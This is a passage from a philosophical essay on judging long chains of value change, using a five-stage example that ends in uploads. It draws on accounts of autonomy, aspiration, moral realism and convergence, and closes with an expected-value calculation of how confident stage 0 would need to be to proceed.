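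By this criterion, the persuaded changed legitimately and the conditioned did not. We couldn't tell this by watching who turned back, because everyone at stages 0 to 3 scores the next stage at +5, so nobody in either population ever wants to stop. The persuaded could have stopped if they had wanted to, but the government made sure that the conditioned never would.

Gandhi's weaker pills are a harder case. He chooses each pill freely and can refuse the next one, so he seems to have as much control as Daniel. But after the first pill, the Gandhi who decides whether to continue has already been changed by the last one he took. If control at each moment is enough, Ammann's criterion amounts to the stepwise standpoint. To condemn the pills, she would have to add that they change Gandhi without engaging his judgment, whereas listening to music engages Daniel's.

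A commenter objected that a change nobody can interrupt can still be acceptable if the person endorses it now and her idealized self would too. The commenter compared this to sensibly crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. Ammann takes the objection seriously, but doubts that anyone has a single idealized self or could know what it would accept. She admits that her standard will sometimes forbid good changes. For example, it would rule out pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless the button respected everyone's control over their own values. She accepts this because she fears that abandoning the standard would have much worse results.

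She also thinks that blocking a legitimate change can be wrong in itself. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper that makes the same argument, concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. If so, people at stage 0 would need to justify restricting those persuaded at stage 2, because the restriction would stop a change that others were making freely. People can also block legitimate changes by accident. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of how people replace a rich value with a simple measure of it. Students who pursue grades may stop noticing curiosity and wisdom, and so have no occasion to start caring about them.

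### Reviewing how a value arose

The philosopher John Christman had earlier proposed a test of whether a person's desires are her own, based on how she acquired them. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three conditions that Christman set out in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). In plainer words, they are:

- The person didn't resist the desire as it developed, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention to how it was developing.
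- Her lack of resistance didn't come from something that inhibits self-reflection.
- Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Christman later changed the test in *The Politics of Persons* (2009), as quoted in Quante's *Autonomous by default* (2012). In this version, a value is a person's own if she wouldn't feel *alienated* from it after reflecting, without distortion and in a variety of conditions, on how she came to hold it. She would be alienated if she felt constrained by the value, wanted to repudiate it, and couldn't fit it into an acceptable story of her life. Christman doesn't require her to approve of it wholeheartedly, because most people have traits that are plainly theirs but that they don't much like.

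A case in Pettigrew's *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021) shows that the two versions can conflict. The government again pushes him into adopting, this time with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. He comes to love the child, learns exactly what the government did, and says he is glad it did.

If he had noticed the messages while they were working, he would surely have resisted them, so his new desire fails the 1991 test. But he now knows the history of his love for the child and doesn't want to reject it, so he seems to pass the 2009 test, unless love counts as a distortion. The 1991 test relies on the person's judgment during the change and the 2009 test on his judgment after it, so using these tests still involves choosing a standpoint, which they were meant to avoid.

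Part of the answer is to ask the new father separately about what he values now and how he came to value it. Christman (1993) notes in *Defending Historical Autonomy* that he himself might love being able to play the piano but hate the methods his crotchety old teacher used. Similarly, the father could love his child and be furious with the government. If he isn't furious, we can still ask why not.

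The conditioned at stage 4 may not be furious either. Christman raised this problem in 1991. He objected to theories on which a person is autonomous if her desires fit together, because someone could manipulate her so thoroughly that her whole life was coherent and followed the manipulator's plan. Telling her where her desires came from wouldn't help if the conditioning also controlled how she reacted to the news. His own test avoids this problem only by ruling out distorted reflection, so its result depends almost entirely on what counts as distortion. The persuaded pose a milder version of the same problem, because implants do some of their thinking from stage 2 onwards. People at stage 0 might call that a distortion, while people at stage 4 might call it an improvement.

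The test is also hypothetical, since the person need not have reflected. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Politics of Persons* raises the objection that someone who had never questioned anything could pass, and that other people would then be judging on her behalf. Quante describes the difficulty more exactly, using an onlooker who imagines how a conditioned person would react to her history. If the onlooker assumes she keeps her present psychology, she will probably approve of that history. If the onlooker relies instead on what people in general would find alienating, the judgment is no longer hers.

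Even a value that someone acquired in a good way may not remain her own. *Beyond History* develops Mele's point that full autonomy also depends on how a person keeps holding a value and how it influences her actions. Suppose the persuaded reach stage 4 through argument and then install software that deletes any doubts about it. They would have acquired their values freely but could no longer give them up.

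### At what time a person has to approve

Pettigrew thinks philosophers have hardly considered what changing preferences mean for autonomy. Many of them hold that a person is autonomous if she would endorse her preferences on reflection, and he asks when she would have to endorse them. If she only has to endorse them while she has them, then a contented addict is autonomous, and so is a person being conditioned, at every stage of the process. If she has to endorse them beforehand, many parents aren't autonomous, because they didn't endorse a parent's preferences until they had them.

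He also asks whether autonomy belongs to a whole person or to each of that person's successive selves. At one o'clock he wants to spend five minutes on social media, but he knows that once he logs on he will want to stay for thirty. He could install an app that logs him off after five. The app would take an option away from his 1:05 self, and many philosophers think that removing someone's options reduces their autonomy. But considered as a whole person, he would be managing his life in a way he will largely endorse.

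He will later be glad of the app, as Odysseus was of his ropes. A fence at stage 2 would not be welcome later, so to defend it in the same way we would have to treat the whole chain as one agent and let stage 0 decide for it. Pettigrew acknowledges that he offers no solutions to these problems.

### Acting on a value one only partly grasps

In the five-stage example, everyone either has a stage's values or doesn't. But a person whose values are changing often spends a long time in between. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls the effort to acquire a new value *aspiration*. *Aspiration*, a review of her book in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes one of her examples, a woman who doesn't enjoy classical music but is trying to become someone who does. She takes music appreciation classes and struggles to stay awake at symphonies.

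Her reason for going is what Callard calls *proleptic*. It rests on a value that she only partly grasps and expects to understand better later. Daniel's suspicion that he was missing something in jazz is also a proleptic reason.

Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, defends the possibility of aspiration against a dilemma she adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson, according to which people can't give themselves new values. If a new value follows from values someone already has, the person is only working out what they were committed to all along. If it doesn't, it must have come from chance or from other people, so the change isn't the person's own doing.

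Callard thinks the dilemma assumes that the earlier self has authority over the later one, either by approving of her or by resolving to become her. That makes sense for a smoker, who thinks more clearly when he resolves to quit than when he craves a cigarette. But someone who doesn't yet have a value is in no better position to judge it than someone who does. The earlier self's only advantage is that she came first, and on that basis even earlier selves would have a stronger claim.

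Callard reverses the relationship, so that the aspirant looks up to the person she is trying to become, and her efforts succeed or fail by that person's standards. This doesn't require the future to cause the past, because the aspirant's present desires cause her to act, and her future self only provides the standard for judging those desires.

Callard doesn't simply leave the judgment to the final self, though. On her account, the aspirant is in conflict between the old and new outlooks, neither fully identifying with the new one nor finding it alien. Justin White describes a similar condition in the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy (2023). In his example, Samantha resolves to stop apologizing when she isn't wrong, but in tense moments she still does it and is disappointed in herself. She hasn't left the old Samantha behind or become the new one. Someone in her position knows something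 of both outlooks and may still decide that the new one was a mistake.

*Choosing to be changed* argues that the values a person holds before a change can justify choosing it. Julia, an English doctor, is considering work in a Syrian hospital and can't know what it would be like or how it would change her. She can still choose on the basis of what she already cares about, which is being a doctor and helping people in need, and her decision is then justified however she turns out. This seems right about the decision, but if Julia came home indifferent to suffering, we could approve of her decision and still think that something had gone wrong.

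Aspiration distinguishes the persuaded population from the conditioned one better than control does. The persuaded have glimpsed something good in a new life, and they can try it out, work to understand it, and give it up if it disappoints them. The conditioned do no such work, and neither does Gandhi, who takes the pills for the money and has no wish to learn what is good about murder.

But someone could work hard to acquire a bad value. A timid young man who admires a gang leader might practise cruelty and struggle against his squeamishness, only dimly aware of what he hopes to gain. Callard admits that aspirants give up known goods for something that may or may not be good. If we judge his efforts by the values of the ruthless man he becomes, he has succeeded.

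A long chain raises a further problem. If people at stage 0 aspire to the values of stage 1, the people at stage 1 set the standard. But they aspire to the values of stage 2, and so on, so the standard keeps moving forward and is never final. People at stage 0 may glimpse something good in the next stage or two, but they can't aspire to stage 4 if they see nothing in it that they want. The transformation would then consist of four aspirations, and nobody would have aspired to all of it.

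### Who certifies the process

All these tests need someone to decide which ways of changing people are acceptable. The people themselves could judge, but the method that changed them may also have shaped their opinion of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes the same problem for theories that count a desire as a person's own if she approves of having it. Oppression can distort her approval as easily as her desire, so we would need a higher approval to check the first, and so on. Defenders usually add conditions, for example that nothing distorts her reflection, but then someone has to decide what counts as distortion.

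The next table gives invented answers to the question of which methods each group would accept.

| Method of changing values | People at stage 0 | Persuaded people at stage 4 | Conditioned people at stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to people who have already changed | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Living the next life for a year, then returning to decide | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| An implant that lets people feel what their neighbours feel | Refuse | Accept | Accept |
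| Secretly drugging the water | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |

People who were persuaded may accept the implant because they have learned that it does no harm, while people who were conditioned accept being secretly drugged because the drugs made them accept it. From stage 0 the two cases look alike, because in both a later group accepts something that the earlier group refuses.

One remedy is to use only methods that people at every stage would accept, which here means conversation and trials. People may agree on methods more easily than on which values to end up with, just as supporters of rival parties can accept the same election. But the rule gives people at each stage a veto, and the Roman senator could use his to rule out any conversation with slaves.

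Christman doubts that any list of forbidden methods could be right for everyone. He says that for any process someone calls a violation of autonomy, he can imagine a person who autonomously wants her choices to come about that way. Someone terrified of change might ask for a drug that makes her braver, and it would be odd to say that she wasn't governing herself. But her consent wouldn't justify putting the drug in her children's water without telling them.

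Quante stops the regress by presuming that people are autonomous unless someone can give a specific reason for doubt. Nobody then has to certify every process in advance, and Quante accepts that the practice rests on trust. This presumption would work well for the persuaded, because if a trial were rigged or an implant had hidden effects, someone could point this out and the others could investigate.

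The presumption works only if someone is able and willing to challenge it. Conditioned people won't object to what was done to them, so a challenge would have to come from people the government hadn't reached, such as any who stayed at stage 0, and they would need access to the records. A government that wanted to condition everyone would therefore have a reason to get rid of both those people and the records.

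### Good processes with bad results

Even if we could agree on which processes are legitimate, a legitimate one might end badly. Armstrong's altruist chose each of his changes, could have stopped at any time and was trying to become a better person, yet he ended up wanting to destroy all life. An illegitimate process can also end well. If a tutor secretly conditioned the Roman senator's son to feel horror at slavery, we would be glad that the son didn't grow up to share his father's opinion of it, even though the tutor had treated him much as the cult treated Elsa.

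Defenders of a process test can reply that whether a change came about legitimately and whether its result is good are separate questions. A fair trial may convict an innocent person and a mob may catch a guilty one, but that is no reason for courts to copy mobs. Similarly, we can say both that the tutor wronged the boy and that the boy's new opinion is better than his father's. Ammann does not claim that a legitimate change is a good one, and suspects that asking whether a change of values is good in itself may be confused, because the change also alters the standard for judging it.

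This reply is sound, but accepting it means giving up the hope that judging the process would spare us from choosing a standpoint. People at stage 0 of the persuaded population still have to decide whether to set off towards a life they score at −4, even if they are promised that nobody will trick them on the way.

We also can't work out what to do afterwards just from knowing that values were changed illegitimately. To make the conditioned uploads want their old life again, someone would have to condition them a second time. It would be better to stop drugging the water, tell them what had happened, and let them think it over. That would be a legitimate process, but it would start from the values that the government gave them.

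Even someone who cares only about outcomes has a reason to prefer the persuaded. Approval is better evidence that a change is good when it comes from people who can spot and reject bad changes than when it comes from people conditioned to approve of anything. But in the five-stage example, the persuaded approve of every step, just as the conditioned do. If none of them ever turned back, they would have some reason to wonder how free their discussions had been.

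## Whether moral realism removes the question

Every standard considered so far draws on what somebody values, or would value, at some stage of the change. *Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. A realist can therefore hope to judge the transformation without siding with any stage:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants.
2. One of these truths concerns whether life at stage 4 is better than life at stage 0.
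3. The scores that people give to the two lives express beliefs about that truth, and beliefs can be mistaken.
4. The date on which someone holds a belief makes no difference to whether it is true.
5. So no stage has authority merely because it came first or last.

People in 1500 were wrong about the age of the Earth and geologists today are roughly right, but not because the geologists came later. In the same way, a moral realist can say that a Roman senator was wrong to approve of slavery without assuming that later values are better.

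### One true set of utilities

Pettigrew examines a version of this argument for individual choices, which he calls the One True Utility Solution. The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood defends something like it. On this view there is one correct measure of how good each outcome is, and a person's own utilities are her best estimates of it. If she is unsure which measure is correct, her utility for an outcome is the average of what the possible measures give it, weighted by her credence in each:

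U(outcome) = Σ P(measure i is correct) × (value of the outcome on measure i)

On a realist view, Blandine, who gave up music for physics, has changed her mind about how worthwhile the two careers are. New parents often talk this way when they say that holding their baby taught them the importance of family.

Pettigrew's example is Effie, who is 20 and wondering whether to join the army. She thinks civilian life is worth 5 and a soldier's life is worth either 9 or 1, with equal probability. Her utility for soldiering is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5, so she is indifferent. She knows that by 30 she will be 90% sure of one answer or the other, but not which. Soldiering will then be worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 to her, or else 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. These average 5, the same as her utility now. She doesn't have to choose between her present and future values, because her present ones already allow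 for everything she expects to learn.

This works only if she has reason to trust her future opinions. Someone who has just taken magic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes he will feel sure he is floating in outer space, but that gives him no reason to believe it now.

Between those extremes, a disagreement can be a reason to move part of the way. Pettigrew borrows a case from Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec in which ten people reason separately about the same evidence. Each time, nine reach the truth and one, a different person each time, gets it wrong. If you are one of the ten, you should be 90% confident in your conclusion. If you then ask one of the others at random and she disagrees, your confidence should fall to 50%, because she is much more likely to disagree if you are the one who is wrong. People at stage 0 who thought the uploads were as reliable as themselves would also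 have to take the uploads' disagreement seriously. If they hear it and still score stage 4 at −4, they must think the uploads are worse judges than they are.

Realism also removes the need to be fair to every stage. Suppose one member of a group decides for everyone. If she listens to the others' beliefs and then acts on her own best estimate of the facts, they can say she got it wrong but not that she treated them unjustly, since they all wanted the truth. If she acts on her own values and ignores theirs, they can complain of unfairness. But if values are beliefs about a moral truth, that complaint disappears, along with the problem of how much weight to give each stage.

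Pettigrew rejects the solution because it needs too many moral facts. He agrees that the destruction of the world is objectively worse than a scratch on his finger. But the solution also requires a fact about whether a life among books is better than one spent in nature, and about exactly how much better. For our chain, there would have to be a fact about exactly how much holding one's children is worth compared with understanding an upload's mathematics. A realist can believe in far fewer moral facts than this. They might think that slavery, or a future without consciousness, is objectively bad, but that no moral fact settles whether to give up the body.

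### Which stage is the better judge

If moral realism is true, we still have to find out what the moral truths are, so the question becomes which stage is most likely to be right about them. People at later stages have more history to learn from, and perhaps better minds. Bostrom has compared our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy at all. If he is right, we should expect uploads to be better at ethics than we are, just as we expect a modern doctor to know more than a medieval one.

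But whatever made the uploads cleverer may also have changed their moral beliefs for reasons unrelated to the truth. The company that made the implants, or competition between copies, could have influenced their values. We can check a doctor's skill by counting the patients who recover, but there is no agreed way to test whether someone has become a better judge of what matters.

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that realists already face this problem with our current values, because natural selection strongly influenced them. Ancestors who saw no reason to protect their children left few descendants. If we had evolved as lions did, men might feel that killing another man's offspring was sometimes called for, and women might not hold it against them. A realist has to explain how natural selection's influence on our values relates to the moral truth.

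If the forces that shaped our values have no relation to the moral truth, our values are probably mostly wrong. Street compares us to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer. The boat might get there, but only by luck. Thinking harder won't fix our values, because we can test a moral judgment only against our other moral judgments, and the same forces shaped those.

The realist could say instead that selection favoured ancestors who could recognize moral truths. Street thinks there is a simpler explanation. Someone who feels that she ought to help those who help her will gain from cooperation whether or not the feeling is true, much as a reflex that pulls her hand off a hot surface protects her without being true or false. We can explain why it was useful to value one's children without supposing any moral facts, whereas we can't explain why it was useful to notice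 cliffs and predators without supposing that they existed.

Street adds that any strong influence on our values raises the same dilemma, not just evolution. A realist therefore has to ask the same question about every step in the chain. This doesn't favour stage 0, whose values come from the blind selection that Street describes. The uploads might have found and removed some of that selection's effects, but they might also have replaced them with the effects of a fiercer competition.

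### Survival as a common factor

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, accepts that realists must explain why our moral beliefs would match moral truths that don't depend on us. The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) sets out his answer. We usually explain a match between two things by supposing that one causes the other or consists of it. Enoch's kind of realist can't say either about moral beliefs and truths, so Enoch looks for a third factor that links them. He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection gave us beliefs that tend to promote survival, so some of our beliefs favour things that really are good, although neither the beliefs nor the truths produced the other. He calls this a "pre-established harmony", as when two clocks agree because the same person set them.

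Critics object that he assumes a moral truth in order to show that we can know moral truths. *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*, by the philosopher Michael Klenk, describes this pattern in several realist replies. Creatures that evolved to survive would find it obvious that survival is good. Realists can answer that we also have to use our eyes to check our eyesight, and we don't conclude from this that our eyesight is unreliable.

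Even if Enoch is right, his reply does little to help us choose between stages. The workers in Bostrom's future of endless drudgery are also the product of selection, and they are even better than we are at surviving and copying themselves. By Enoch's reasoning, they could be as confident as we are that their values point towards the good. Yet most people would think they had stopped valuing nearly everything good except survival.

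### Reformers who see a little further

A realist who wants to favour later stages needs evidence that values tend to improve. Huemer (2016) offers some in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Every country has outlawed slavery. By modern standards there were no democracies in 1800, and by his count about half of all countries had since become democratic. Torture, conquest and duelling lost their respectability. Huemer points out that these changes all fit one outlook, which treats people as moral equals and opposes gratuitous violence.

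He thinks biological evolution is far too slow to explain this. Americans turned against racial segregation in the 1960s, but not because segregationists were having fewer children. He also finds it hard to believe that a separate economic cause happened to push each practice in the same direction. His own explanation is that liberal values are roughly correct and that people have a weak ability to see this.

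The ability to see moral truth can be weak because nobody has to see the whole truth at once. In every period a few people are slightly less biased than their neighbours and notice some of their society's errors. John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but thought atheists should not be tolerated, because he believed promises and oaths couldn't bind them. Once his readers had accepted religious tolerance, it was easier for later generations to extend it to atheists. Huemer expects reformers to win more often than they lose, since they tend to argue better and have more influence.

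Huemer's history therefore consists of small steps, each taken by people whose values the earlier steps had changed. Gandhi's pills follow the same pattern. But if Huemer is right, something pulls history's steps towards the truth, while the pills take Gandhi away from it.

To trust a new series of steps, we would need to know that the same pull was operating. The persuaded population, who argue and watch their neighbours, resemble Locke's readers. But an implant could change people even if the better argument was against the change. The pioneers may also be unlike Huemer's reformers, since the first people to upload might be those who cared least about their bodies.

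### Convergence as evidence

If moral truths exist and people can discover them, we would expect societies with different starting points to come to agree, as astronomers in Japan and Egypt agree about the age of the Earth. Huemer thinks the spread of liberal values is agreement of this kind. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill doubt that it will continue.

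We would think that values had improved whether or not they had, because we judge the past by the values it led to. The trend could also have other causes. Liberalism may be one wave of change that might have gone another way if, say, China had industrialized first. It may suit industrial economies, in which case it could fade when the economy no longer needs human labour. Or countries may have copied one another to avoid wars and trade more easily. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church reported a revelation against polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, although it was once a defining feature of their church.

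Moorhouse and MacAskill also question how far the mechanism behind past progress extends. Many oppressed groups won their rights by organizing and protesting. Chickens can't, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. Designers might create digital minds that never complain of their servitude because they enjoy it.

Present agreement is also a poor guide to future agreement, since people agree about health and wealth partly because these help with almost any goal. Once everyone is healthy and rich, someone who values pleasure and someone who values getting what one wants may choose very different lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare people today to walkers who have each gone ten metres from the same spot, in any direction. The walkers are still close together, but they could be far apart after a hundred miles.

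Convergence would be better evidence if it came from people who couldn't influence one another. Suppose one population uploaded itself, another enhanced its biology and a third did neither, and all three independently concluded that physical closeness matters less than people had thought. That would be stronger evidence than agreement among uploads who all had the same implants. It still wouldn't prove that they had found a moral truth. Separate populations might arrive at the same values because those values help them compete, just as flight evolved more than once because wings are useful.

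### A destination that looks terrible from here

In *Values determined by “stopping” properties*, Armstrong gives another reason for distrusting some kinds of realism. If we let people reflect until they found the moral truth, we would need some sign that they had found it, and any sign we chose would be another local stopping rule, like the lotus-eaters' contentment. He therefore cares more about where the process leads than about how sensible it sounds.

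In the comments he adds that anyone who recommends a destination should be able to show people today that they could accept it, even if parts of it seem odd to them. Realists who can't show this, he argues, should let him tie the process to our present values. He thinks this would change little if they are right about the destination.

A realist can reply that the stopping rule measures what is good without defining it, as a thermometer does with temperature. This is a fair answer about what moral truth is. In practice, though, we would have only the rule to go by, and a faulty rule would also give a settled answer.

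The demand that the destination look acceptable now is more open to challenge, because past progress often looked wrong to the people who came before it. Most Americans in 1800, for example, would have thought interracial marriage was wrong. Locke would presumably have been alarmed by a society that trusted atheists, so tying the future to his values could have done atheists serious harm. Armstrong's claim that an anchor would change little if the destination is good therefore fails for some of the changes we most admire.

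Earlier people's horror at a change doesn't show that the change is good, either. Locke's alarm rested partly on a factual belief, that atheists wouldn't keep their word, and he could have learned otherwise by watching them do business. We could relax Armstrong's test and ask whether the result still looks unacceptable to the original people once they know the relevant facts. If it does, realists may still be right to recommend the change, but they need independent evidence that the later judges are reliable. Without it, refusing to begin the change seems reasonable.

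### Truths that leave the choice open

Realists can believe that a question has more than one right answer. Pettigrew imagines Franklin, who wants part of his pension to go to health charities but knows that by the time he retires he will prefer educational ones. Neither preference seems irrational. A realist could say that both causes are good and that morality permits either. Similarly, the moral truth might rule out stage 4 but permit stopping at either stage 2 or stage 3. People would then have to choose between stages 2 and 3 by their own values, which differ from stage to stage.

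Some moral truths may also give different people different reasons. Most of us think a mother has a reason to save her own child that a stranger doesn't have. If people have similar reasons to favour their own kind, those at stage 0 might be right to protect a human future, and uploads might be equally right to protect a future for uploads. The two groups could then conflict even if both knew the whole moral truth.

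Huemer thinks that the special importance people give to their own group looks like a cultural bias, and that the importance they give to their own children looks like an evolutionary one. But if an evolutionary origin is enough to discredit a belief, it also threatens the belief that survival is good, which Enoch's reply to Street relies on. Realists who want to dismiss our preference for our own kind need some other way to separate biases from insights.

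Knowing the moral truth might not settle what to do. Clarke-Doane (2026) argues this in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* against Timothy Williamson, who holds that we know many moral truths that don't depend on our minds. On Clarke-Doane's view, someone at stage 0 could know it is a fact that she ought to upload and still face the question of whether to do it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill raise a more practical worry, that people who learned the moral truth might not act on it. They expect it to strike most people as weird or even alien. If moral beliefs automatically motivate us, people may avoid learning truths that would require sacrifices. If they don't, people may accept the truth and carry on as before, as many of us do when we agree that we should give to charity. Even a patient explanation might fail. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the task to trying to convince a Sumerian priest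 in 2500 BC that online privacy matters.

### What anti-realists can offer instead

Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths independent of everyone's attitudes, but they can still say that people make moral mistakes. Street describes one such view, on which a person has a reason to do something if she would still think so after making her values consistent with one another and with the facts. A man who thinks that outsiders deserve worse treatment is mistaken if he would give up that opinion after checking it against his other values. Evolution poses no special problem for this view, because it gave us the attitudes we start from, and those attitudes set the standard.

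This account lets us criticize people at each stage, but it may not settle which stage's values we should follow. People at stage 0 and people at stage 4 might each make their values fully coherent and still disagree with each other, and on this view neither group would be wrong.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think such disagreement is likely even between people whose views seem close. Suppose two people both conclude that only pleasure matters. They could still disagree about which experiences are the most pleasant, how to trade intensity against duration, and which kinds of brain or computer produce the most pleasure for the resources used. They may also reflect in different ways, one trusting her intuitions and the other preferring simple principles. If there is no moral truth to guide them, it would be a remarkable coincidence if they reached exactly the same view.

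People who can't agree may still be able to trade. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering. On a much larger scale, people who want an ordinary good human life might keep the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to those who want as much happiness as possible, so that each group gets nearly everything it hoped for.

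People at stage 0 and uploads could share the future in a similar way, as long as some people stayed at stage 0 and could hold the uploads to the bargain. If everyone moves on, nobody is left to trade on behalf of the original values.

### Choosing without knowing who is right

People at stage 0 may not know whether moral realism is true, or whether the uploads would be good judges if it were. Suppose they have to choose between staying as they are and going all the way to stage 4. By their own scores, they would lose 4 by going. But if later stages track the moral truth, going would be a gain of 12. Let p be their credence that later stages do track it. The expected result of going is

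12p − 4(1 − p) = 16p − 4

This is positive only if p is more than 4/16, so they should go only if their credence exceeds 25%. Their credence should be higher if people at each stage would change through argument and experience than if they would change through competition or through implants that directly alter what they want.

The answer changes if they can build a fence at stage 2, which they score at +6. If stage 2 is worth 6 whoever is right, going to stage 4 is better only if 16p − 4 is more than 6, which requires a credence above 62.5%.

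The calculation also leaves out the possibility that uploading is much worse than they think. Suppose they give a 40% chance to the gain of 12, a 50% chance to the loss of 4, and a 10% chance to a loss of 40, perhaps because the uploads turn out not to be conscious. The expected result is 4.8 − 2 − 4 = −1.2, so they should stay, even though their credence that later stages track the truth is well above 25%.

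The most disputed part of the calculation is the comparison between the 4 and the 12. Pettigrew notes that the One True Utility Solution needs every possible measure of objective value to use the same scale. Here the loss comes from stage 0's preferences and the gain from a moral truth that people at stage 0 may not understand. The uploads score the move from stage 0 to stage 4 as a gain of 60, but we don't know how many of stage 0's units one of theirs is worth. The credence needed depends heavily on that exchange rate.

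| Gain if later stages track the truth, in stage 0's units | Credence needed to go |
|---|---|
| 6 (an upload's unit is worth a tenth of stage 0's) | 40% |
| 12 (a fifth) | 25% |
| 60 (the same) | 6.25% |
| 396 (6.6 times as much) | 1% |

Some philosophers think there is no correct way to compare the stakes of different moral views, which would make these thresholds meaningless. Others accept such comparisons but worry that a very unlikely view could then decide everything if its stakes were enormous. People at stage 0 could avoid comparing stakes by acting on whichever view they thought most likely. They would then go ahead only if their credence was above 50%, whether the possible gain was 12 or 12 million, and they would have to ignore a 49% chance of a moral catastrophe.
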